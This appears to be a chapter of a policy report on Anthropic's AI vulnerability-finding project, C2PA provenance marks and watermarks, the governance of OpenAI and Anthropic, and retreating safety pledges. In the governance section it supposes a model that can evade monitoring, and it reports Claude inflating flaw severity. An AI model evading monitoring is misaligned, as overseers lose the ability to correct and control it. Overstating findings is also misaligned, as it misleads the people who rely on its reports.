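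False alarms waste some of that time. According to Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, three of the five flaws that Mythos Preview reported in it were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Five reports is a tiny sample, and by November the outside firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they had checked. But the confirmed findings include real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the affected code is hard to reach.

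Claude also tends to exaggerate how serious a flaw is. Garrity found that among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers put 51.3% in those categories. A volunteer who trusts Claude's rating may put off more important work.

Anthropic sent most of its reports without its main safeguard, human review. Of the 5,087 flaws it had reported by November, 3,225 went to maintainers without a check by an outside firm. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, but others may have had to do the checking themselves.

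OpenAI has tried to take on more of the repair work through *Patch the Planet* (2026), a project with the security firm Trail of Bits in which engineers review the findings and help write the patches. They have identified 858 issues in 41 projects and produced 263 patches, of which maintainers have accepted 143. That is about one accepted patch for every six issues, compared with one for every 60 suspected flaws in Anthropic's larger effort. The comparison favours OpenAI because it worked with far fewer projects, which had agreed to take part, and Anthropic's effort has led to more than four times as many fixes. Still, the difference in rates suggests that a report with a tested patch is much more useful to a busy maintainer than a report alone.

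Outsiders also find Anthropic's figures hard to check. About five months into the project, Garrity compared Anthropic's headline count of 421 patched flaws with its detailed records, which showed only 202. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but anyone could have made the comparison. Schneier objects that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it. Some delay in publishing details is justified while flaws remain unpatched, but that doesn't explain why the two counts differ.

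### How much the head start helped

The restriction was always temporary. Anthropic argues that defenders needed the time because rivals would catch up, though critics can fairly ask what the restriction achieved if that was going to happen anyway. GPT-6 Cyber appeared seven months after Glasswing began. In those months, partners repaired some of the world's most widely used software, and open-source maintainers patched at least 629 flaws. Attackers can no longer use those flaws against anyone who has installed the updates.

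Much of the time was wasted, though. In November, thousands of reported flaws were still open, and others had not yet been checked or reported. Garrity found 18 that the maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them. In one case, according to VulnCheck, the security company AISLE found a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. If other defenders can find the same flaws, attackers may be able to as well, so a confirmed finding loses value the longer it goes unreported or unfixed.

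OpenAI's restrictions have extended the head start, since an attacker can't simply sign up for GPT-6 Cyber. But Anthropic and OpenAI can't stop another developer from releasing an equally capable model without safeguards, and an open-weight release would be the hardest to contain. Anthropic's June forecast of 6 to 12 months runs from December 2026 to June 2027.

### When patching causes outages

Anthropic has advised organisations to spend less time testing patches before installing them. This closes flaws sooner, but a patch can break something. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, describes a run of failures between 11 and 17 November 2026 that affected Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), among others.

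The NSA outage is the only one that an official has linked to patching after an AI discovery. AI had helped find widespread flaws in PHP, a programming language many websites use, which led to urgent calls for updates. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after the patching, including at the NSA. The agency said its network went down during scheduled routine maintenance. Both accounts could be true, but neither shows whether more testing would have prevented the failure.

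The evidence linking the other outages to Glasswing is weaker. Microsoft blamed part of its outage on a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer. It didn't say what the fix was for, but it said AI had not caused the outage. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. The government and the companies said that nothing linked the outages or pointed to a cyberattack. The PHP updates caused some other limited outages and delays, but Grantham-Philips and colleagues don't connect any of the failures to Glasswing.

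Even if hurried patching causes more outages, it can be the right choice. Suppose a bank can install a patch now or test it for a week first. Skipping the test adds a 2% chance of a $10 million outage, an expected cost of $200,000. If a successful attack would cost $50 million, waiting is worse whenever it raises the chance of a successful attack by more than 0.4 percentage points.

Better hacking tools raise that chance, so more organisations will have reason to hurry. Organisations can lower it with protections that don't depend on any single patch, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. Anthropic also recommends these protections, which can give an organisation time to test a patch properly.

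## Marking AI-made images and video: the C2PA standard

No company can ensure on its own that viewers know when a picture came from an AI model. The developer has to mark the picture, editing software has to keep the mark, and the social platform has to read it and show a label. Camera makers can also help by attaching a record to real photographs, which makes them easier to distinguish from generated ones.

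In 2021 Microsoft, Adobe, the BBC and three others began developing a shared standard for marking AI-made images and video, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Their group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), publishes the standard openly. The marks are known publicly as Content Credentials.

### How the record works

Software that supports the standard attaches a record, called a manifest, to the file. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the manifest contains statements about the file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. It also contains a hash of the file's contents, like the hashes Anthropic publishes for undisclosed security flaws. Changing a single pixel changes the hash, so the manifest matches only one version of the picture.

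The company then signs the manifest with a secret key. Anyone can check this digital signature with the matching public key, and a certificate identifies the key's owner. C2PA (2025) built this system on existing technology, including a widely used type of certificate, to make adoption easier.

Suppose a newspaper receives a picture whose record names OpenAI as the issuer. The newspaper's software recalculates the hash, which shows whether someone has altered the picture. It then checks the signature, which shows whether someone has altered the record. Finally, it checks that the certificate's issuer is on a list of trusted issuers, in case a forger signed the record with a home-made key. Ordinary photo metadata, such as the date and camera model, has no signature, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026). But anyone can delete a signed record, leaving no sign that the picture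 ever had one.

### From the generator to the viewer

Imagine that someone asks ChatGPT for a realistic picture of a flooded street, brightens it and posts it online. The record can disappear at every stage:

1. ChatGPT makes the picture, and OpenAI attaches a signed record that says so. Some other generators attach nothing.
2. The user saves the picture. A screenshot loses the record because it creates a new file. With OpenAI's video app Sora, the download button kept the record but the browser's "Save as" command did not, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports.
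3. The user brightens the picture, so the old hash no longer matches. An editor that supports the standard can write a new record when it exports the file, as C2PA recommends. Other editors may drop the record or leave one that no longer fits.
4. The user posts the picture. Platforms usually convert uploads to a new file, which often removes the record. A platform can read the record first, but not all do.
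5. The platform decides what to show. It may put a label on the picture, hide one in the description, or use the information only internally.
6. A viewer downloads the picture and posts it elsewhere. If the first platform didn't attach a record to the download, the second has nothing to read.

These losses compound. If nine in ten pictures got through each of the first five stages, only 59% would reach viewers with a label. A company that made its own stage perfect would raise that share to 66%.

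### Why developers add a watermark as well

Google's SynthID puts the mark in the picture itself by slightly changing the pixels, in a pattern that people can't see but a trained detector can. The mark can survive a screenshot or a change of file format. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of AI security, reports that its robustness to common edits is over 99%.

A watermark holds much less information than a manifest. It can indicate that OpenAI's tools made a picture, but it can't list later edits. Checking it also requires a detector, which the company may keep private, whereas anyone can check a signature. OpenAI therefore uses both. It has attached Content Credentials to images since 2024, and in May 2026 it added Google's SynthID watermark and opened a public checking tool, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI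 ecosystem* (2026). It is unusual for OpenAI to depend on a main rival for a safety tool. Apple, Nvidia, ElevenLabs and Kakao are also working with Google on SynthID, according to Massin's *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (2026).

There is independent evidence that the combination helps. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues posted AI-made files on four platforms and downloaded them again where they could. Most of the original marks were gone, but Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still detect theirs.

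Watermarks are weaker against deliberate removal, and the same security survey concludes that none is safe from a determined attacker who knows exactly how it works. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, looked for detectors from thirteen companies. It found six and fooled five of them.

### Who has adopted the standard

The coalition has hundreds of members, including Intel, Sony, Nikon and the Associated Press. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI sit on its steering committee, and TikTok announced in July 2026 that it was joining them, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). Twitter was a member until Elon Musk bought it and renamed it X.

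In October 2023, Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera with built-in Content Credentials. Adobe has supported them in Photoshop since 2021, and Sony cameras and Google's Pixel 10 phone added support in 2025, according to Makeinfluence's *Content Credentials (C2PA)*, a marketing guide.

Membership in the coalition is a poor guide to whether a company uses Content Credentials. In September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues found valid Content Credentials in files from Grok, which Musk's xAI makes, although X had left the coalition. An image from Meta AI had only ordinary metadata, even though Meta helps run the coalition.

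### What happens when people upload marked files

The Washington Post made one video with Sora in October 2025, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube labeled the video, but the label, "Altered or synthetic content", was in the description, and viewers had to click to see it.

Larger tests give a better idea of how often labels appear. Indicator published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos that same month. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports Indicator's repeat of the test in March 2026, which used more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Rijsbosch and colleagues made 17 files with ten tools in September and checked for labels 24 hours after uploading them.

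| Test | Sample | Posts with a label |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | 1 video on 8 platforms | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on 5 platforms | 169 (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 files on 5 platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads on 4 platforms | 36 (61%): Instagram 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59%, X 41% |

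Labelling has probably improved. Every platform except Instagram did better in Indicator's second audit than in its first. Instagram's apparent rise from 14% to 82% is less informative, because the tests used different tools and the later one included only 17 files on Instagram.

Platforms still label AI-made content inconsistently. In March, YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, but in September it missed an OpenAI video. TikTok missed an image and a video from OpenAI, although it says it reads C2PA records. Some labels are also easy to overlook. Among the ordinary posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected, only 60% of Instagram's AI labels were visible without opening the description.

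The results are worse for posts that could mislead people about public events. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 400 posts found with search terms such as "war", "flood" and "trump", and identified 43 as deepfakes, fakes that a viewer could take for genuine. Only 14, or 33%, had a platform label. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be between about 20% and 47%. The count may also miss the most convincing fakes, because the researchers included only posts with clear signs of manipulation. The rate is probably low partly because people who want to deceive remove the marks or choose tools that don't add any.

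### Who pays for the marks and who controls the label

Developers bear the cost of adding and maintaining the marks, but platforms decide whether anyone benefits from them. Platforms may have a reason not to label AI-made posts, since they earn money from engagement, and Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which people engaged less with posts labelled that way. Hany Farid, who studies digital forgeries at UC Berkeley, told Indicator that disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms".

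Adopting Content Credentials is a collective action problem with little natural pressure to cooperate. A platform that ignores them still displays every picture perfectly, and most users never notice that the credentials are missing. The USB standard is different because a device that departs from it is a nuisance to its owner.

Split incentives can't be the whole explanation, though. Google and Meta own both AI generators and large platforms, so they could fix much of the chain themselves. Yet in Indicator's first audit, both regularly failed to label content from their own tools. Technical difficulty doesn't seem to explain this either, since Brendan Quinn, who heads the press standards body IPTC, said platforms had the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" if they made it a priority.

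Open-weight models are harder to deal with because anyone who downloads an image generator can run it on their own computer and delete the code that adds the mark. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) lists such local use among the cases in which provenance schemes fail. Marking therefore works best for people who aren't trying to hide their use of AI. They may well make most AI content, but the people who do hide it pose a greater risk to voters and fraud victims.

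### What the law has changed

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one, unless they are acting in a purely personal capacity. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. A provider that fails to mark its output now risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

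The code is voluntary and gives companies a recognised way to comply. It combines signed metadata with imperceptible watermarks, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), much as OpenAI had done in May. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. The signatories named by the European Commission (2026) include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Black Forest Labs, which releases open-weight image models.

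In October OpenAI extended its marking to text in the EU, and said it did so to comply with the AI Act. Because the act requires every provider to mark its output, a company that does so no longer risks losing users to rivals that don't, except those that break the law. Platforms face less direct pressure. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest ones to reduce serious risks to society, but labelling deepfakes is only one of the measures it suggests.

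Since August, California has gone further by requiring large AI providers to embed a hidden mark in images, video and audio, offer users a visible one and supply a free detection tool, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). On 30 September the state extended the law to smaller providers and changed some of the requirements, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains.

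From 1 January 2027, *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), an amendment reproduced by AGORA, requires platforms with more than two million monthly users to detect standard provenance data. They must also show users what it contains and must not knowingly remove it where keeping it is technically feasible. Websites that offer AI generators for download may not knowingly host ones that don't add marks, although this can't affect copies people already have. Rules for camera makers start in 2028.

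These duties address the stages where the audits found the most failures, but the penalty is small. At $5,000 a day, a single violation that lasted all year would cost a platform about $1.8 million.

Google signed the EU code but warned that overlapping labels and legal notices could confuse people. Marking files also poses a privacy risk. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary maker registers her editing software with her name and email address, then anonymously passes footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters. If the software puts her details in the file's record, the footage could expose her. California's rules for platforms are meant to limit this risk by covering only data that can't reasonably be linked to a particular user.

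### What a label cannot show

Content Credentials describe a file's history but don't prove that its content is true, as *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) stresses. A genuine photograph of a 2019 flood can carry a valid record and still mislead people if someone posts it as today's news. A camera could also sign a photograph of an AI-made picture on a screen, and the record would correctly show that a camera took the photograph.

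A post with an AI label can still be true. For example, a charity might use a generated picture to illustrate accurate figures about hunger. Some of the research that Rijsbosch and colleagues review found that labels made people less likely to believe true claims of this kind.

The same research found that labels can make people more likely to believe misleading AI content that has no label. As labels become common, viewers may assume that anything without one is real, which the audits show would be a mistake. OpenAI's checking tool avoids encouraging this assumption. If it finds neither a record nor a watermark, it doesn't rule out OpenAI as the picture's source, because someone may have removed both.

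## Ownership and boards: OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust

Marking AI-made pictures costs a developer little, but delaying a profitable model could cost it billions. OpenAI could also lose billions by keeping its 2018 promise to help a safety-minded rival that gets close to human-level AI before it does. In an ordinary company, investors who dislike such a sacrifice can vote out the directors, and the new directors can appoint a chief executive who will reverse the decision. Rivals know this, so they may doubt a promise even if they trust the person who made it.

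In the stag hunt, Firm A took care only if it thought Firm B was at least 50% likely to be careful. Suppose A is 80% sure that B's chief executive means to be careful, but thinks there is a 50% chance that investors would replace a careful chief executive with someone who rushes. A then puts the chance that B will be careful at 40% (0.8 × 0.5), so it rushes. If B's ownership structure cut the risk of replacement to 25%, A's estimate would rise to 60%, and A would be careful. OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted structures that might have this effect.

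### What a public benefit corporation may do

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must consider shareholders, the company's stated public purpose, and the people affected by the company's conduct, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October to go public. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

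This duty gives directors a legal defense for turning down money. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press article, the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Musk's offer was so high that refusing it would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

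The law doesn't specify how much profit directors should give up. A board that considered the dangers of a model and released it anyway would probably have done its duty. Only shareholders, not people harmed by the model, can sue over how the board balanced profit against those dangers. In a listed company, they need to hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

Shareholders of a public benefit corporation normally still elect its directors, and they can vote to give up the status. Musk's xAI started as a public benefit corporation in Nevada but had dropped the status by May 2024, as CNBC later reported. The legal form therefore protects a careful company only while the people who choose its directors want it to. OpenAI and Anthropic have each taken most of the power to choose directors away from ordinary investors.

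### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a business under the nonprofit's control. In December 2024 it proposed to end that control, but it dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states. On 28 October 2025 it completed a different reorganisation, in which the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group.

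The foundation received about 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%. It also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them, so its power does not depend on the size of its stake.

The two attorneys general agreed not to oppose the reorganisation on several conditions:

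- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' profits.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. It can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the company's own rules would allow the release.
- The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board, but may attend its meetings.
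- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

The first condition goes further than the law on public benefit corporations, which would let directors weigh safety against profit. The conditions also give two attorneys general a reason to watch OpenAI. Anthropic was never a charity, so attorneys general have no comparable power over it.

The weak point is that the foundation and the company have had nearly the same directors. When the reorganisation took effect, every foundation director except Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, were not on the company's board. Even then, most of the foundation directors who would have to overrule the company's board could also be members of it.

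### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had strong formal powers before the reorganisation too, and it used them on 17 November 2023. Four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board.

Microsoft offered Altman a job instead. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to follow him unless the directors resigned. Many of them stood to lose money, because OpenAI had been arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days. According to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, the board reversed the dismissal to keep him and key staff from going to Microsoft. Three of the four directors who had voted against Altman left the board,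 including Helen Toner, the policy researcher who later testified to the Senate about distillation.

The episode shows that a board can have undisputed legal authority and still lose if the staff can leave and an investor will hire them. Its implications for safety are less clear. A law firm's review for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If so, the board also lacked the information it needed to use its power well.

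The directors gave the staff almost no explanation at the time. A board that published clear evidence of a danger might keep more of its employees' support. Nobody has tested this, and employees now have far more money at stake.

### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust, explains that it would gradually gain the power to elect most of the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the five trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trustees choose their own successors.

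Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, to the board in April 2026. This gave the directors chosen by the trust a majority in practice for the first time. One of them resigned in May, and the seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on LessWrong. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have broken a tie.

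Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 with a new arrangement. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Holder | Vote | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, from one share | No |
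| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board, with one share | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The general vote decides shareholder resolutions and elects three of the seven directors. The founders therefore control those seats even if every other shareholder votes against them. If a majority of the founders can't agree, their votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The founders lose their share of the vote once the number of them still at the company has been below three for 90 days.

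The trust elects three directors by itself. It also nominates the seventh, who may cast the deciding vote, but Ortutay reports that appointing or removing this director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Stock-exchange rules normally require such committees to be independent. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most of the board, and that it has used the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The trust's majority therefore helps the founders limit the trust's power.

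The trust's power has no expiry date, but the founders and shareholders can end it by dissolving the trust. All seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders would have to agree, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), so a single founder could block it. The founders apparently can't dissolve the trust with their special share alone, since Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), describes them as able to overrule it together with the employees.

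### A six-month delay at each company

Suppose each company has a finished model that would bring in $1 billion a month. Late tests suggest it can sometimes evade monitoring, and the safety team wants six months to investigate. The delay would cost about $6 billion, and a rival may launch a similar model in the meantime.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can approve the delay** | Management, the company's board or the foundation's safety committee | Management or a majority of the board |
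| **Who can block it** | The company's board, unless the safety committee has ordered the delay | A majority of the board |
| **Who can replace the directors** | The foundation | The founders for three seats, the trust for three, and both for the seventh |
| **What outside investors can do** | Sell their shares or refuse to provide more money | The same, or help the founders dissolve the trust |

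If the chief executive wants the delay and investors object, both structures protect the decision. OpenAI's investors elect no directors. Anthropic's public shareholders could propose a resolution demanding the release, but the founders could vote it down on their own. Either board could still overrule its chief executive, although OpenAI's directors could not cite the lost $6 billion as a reason.

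The structures differ more if the chief executive wants to release the model and the overseers want to wait. OpenAI's safety committee can order a halt directly. The foundation's board could probably undo the order by changing the committee's members, since boards normally control their own committees, but it would have to explain itself to two attorneys general.

Anthropic's trustees can't order a halt, because they have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They have to work through the directors they elect. If their three directors vote to wait and the founders' three vote to release, the seventh decides. If that director favours release, the trust can do little, because replacing its own three directors wouldn't change the count and it needs the committee's consent to replace the seventh. Even where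 replacing directors could win the vote, it takes time, and a company can launch a model in a day.

If the seventh director sides with the trust, the delay stands unless the founders take further action. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that in a dispute over holding back an advanced model, founders and employees could ally to neutralise the trust. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, or about $44 million each on average. A delay that lowered the share price by 10% would cost the average employee over $4 million on paper. Many employees joined Anthropic because of its mission, and some would accept that loss for safety, but the trustees can't count on them to do so.

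### Whether the structures make promises believable

A rival deciding whether to slow down can be fairly confident that public shareholders won't dismiss Anthropic's leaders for slowing down too. Amazon and Google together own over a quarter of Anthropic, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), but their shares carry no general vote. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares, so they would personally lose less if the share price fell. OpenAI's leaders answer to a foundation that is supposed to put safety first, and investors can't replace its directors either.

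Money still gives investors some influence. Anthropic owes about $70.7 billion in the year from October 2026, mostly for computing, under contracts it has already signed. It owes roughly $35 billion of that every six months, whether or not it has a new model on sale. It expected to keep about $117 billion from going public and the accompanying share sale, so it could afford to delay a new model by six months once. A company that expected to need new money soon would have less freedom to delay. Some of Anthropic's suppliers also have contractual rights over when it can draw on promised financing, though Zinner points out that having these rights doesn't show that the suppliers have used them to apply pressure.

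Protection from investors also helps leaders who want to rush. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and two founders control most of them at Google's parent company, but few people would take this as evidence that either company will slow down. Anthropic's founders' share makes a promise more believable only to people who already trust the founders. The trust is meant to reassure people who don't, and its weakest point is its control over the deciding board seat.

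Rivals would also need to know the rules. As of 7 October, loops noted, Anthropic had not published the agreement that governs the trust or a separate voting agreement that might restrict which directors the trust can choose. Going public has revealed more of the arrangement, and Gadinis thinks the flow of information from a listed company could matter as much as its formal structure. OpenAI also plans to go public, but Altman said in September that it had delayed the listing.

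### Power in a few hands

Fried and Reiter, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, object that OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions from people who want profits and then let self-appointed individuals decide how much profit to sacrifice. Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker, kept an independent board for its social mission after Unilever bought it, and that board and Unilever later fought in court. Fried and Reiter think the conflict at the AI companies may be unmanageable.

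This complaint is not very persuasive on behalf of investors, who bought their shares after Anthropic warned them that they would generally have no effect on any shareholder vote. But the public never agreed to the arrangement and has more to lose if the insiders judge badly. The founders each hold about 240 million ordinary shares, which together make up roughly a tenth of the company. After their planned donations, they would own about 2% and still have at least 50.1% of the general vote.

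Such a small group can easily mistake its own interests for everyone's. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told Ortutay that people inside the "Silicon Valley bubble" may not even ask the right questions about what benefits the public. Outsiders on the trust could help, but Mowshowitz describes it as a body for good governance, not for AI safety. Its four current members are a global health executive, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist. They can hire technical advice, though they would have to recognise when they need it.

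There is no publicly known case of OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's trust changing a decision about safety. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but nothing public suggests that the trust made it do so. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in November 2025 whether OpenAI's committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. The committee may have done either quietly, and managers may fix problems before it meets because they know it can intervene. Rivals can't see either effect, so neither gives them much reason to be more careful.

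Fan and Nguyen, two law professors who compared the governance of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, propose that the law require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. This would cover companies that would never set up such a committee voluntarily. The requirement would do more for cooperation if each committee could also halt a release and had to tell the public whenever it did.

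## Promises to slow down or stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made the unusual promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It said it feared a race in the last stage of development that would leave too little time for safety precautions. A leading company that believed the promise would have one fewer competitor to worry about and could test for longer.

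OpenAI left it unclear when the promise would apply. A typical trigger "might be" a better-than-even chance of success within two years, with the details to follow in case-by-case agreements. If a rival's researchers put its chance at 60% and OpenAI's researchers put it at 40%, OpenAI hasn't specified whose estimate counts. OpenAI could also decide that the promise doesn't apply because the rival isn't careful enough, or because OpenAI's own work is just as far along. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, the legal researcher Nicholas Felstead (2025) remarks that it is premature to worry about OpenAI changing its criteria, because it hasn't set any.

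Anthropic is the natural test case for OpenAI's promise. It presents itself as the safety-minded developer, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes it as currently winning the AI race. Karpf's evidence is commercial, so it doesn't show that Anthropic is close to AGI. But OpenAI has given no sign that it will stop competing with Anthropic.

OpenAI's 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause as one way the company had aligned its incentives with a good outcome. In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that omitted the promise, and Euronews (2026) concluded that the company would no longer step aside. That month Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the remedy is to share the technology so widely that nobody holds the ring. Helping one project finish first fits badly with that aim. OpenAI doesn't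 appear to have formally withdrawn the Charter, but a rival would be unwise to rely on its promise.

### How rivals came into the safety frameworks

A company can also promise to take certain precautions regardless of what its rivals do. Suppose its new model could help a beginner make a biological weapon, and the safeguards will take another six months to finish. An unconditional promise would require the company to wait even if a competitor were already selling a similar model, while a conditional one would allow it to release its model once a competitor had released a similar one.

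Rivals can count on an unconditional promise. In the stag hunt, that is enough to make being careful their better choice, but in a prisoner's dilemma they exploit the promise. A conditional promise limits how much the careful company loses, but it also lets every company excuse its own carelessness by pointing to someone else's.

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it introduced in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't meet them, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The promise was close to unconditional, but from October 2024, a note in the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same danger level without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk openly and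 press the US government to regulate.

OpenAI added a similar exception to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the other developer's. The reasoning is that a better-protected system adds little danger when one with the same dangerous ability is already available without protection.

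One careless release could lower standards across the industry. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and a rival released a dangerous model with safeguards rated 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be the more careful of the two. A third company with a similar clause could then lower its safeguards too. The condition about overall risk should limit the drop, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met that condition.

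Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect. Semafor reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. In the policy, Anthropic argues that if only careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research.

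Time reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders thought both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The company also promised regular safety roadmaps and risk reports, with outside review of some reports. Outsiders gained something from the change, since METR's criticism of Anthropic's staff survey in May concerned a report of this kind.

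Many outsiders nevertheless thought Anthropic had broken its word, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Mowshowitz asks, "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?" A pledge that a company would abandon under pressure protects nobody, so admitting this early has some value. But the admission also gives rivals good reason to discount whatever Anthropic promises next.

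### The calls for a slower pace

Within four months, in June 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research arm, called for a mechanism that would let developers and governments slow or pause frontier development together (Quartz, 2026). They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human help. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner".

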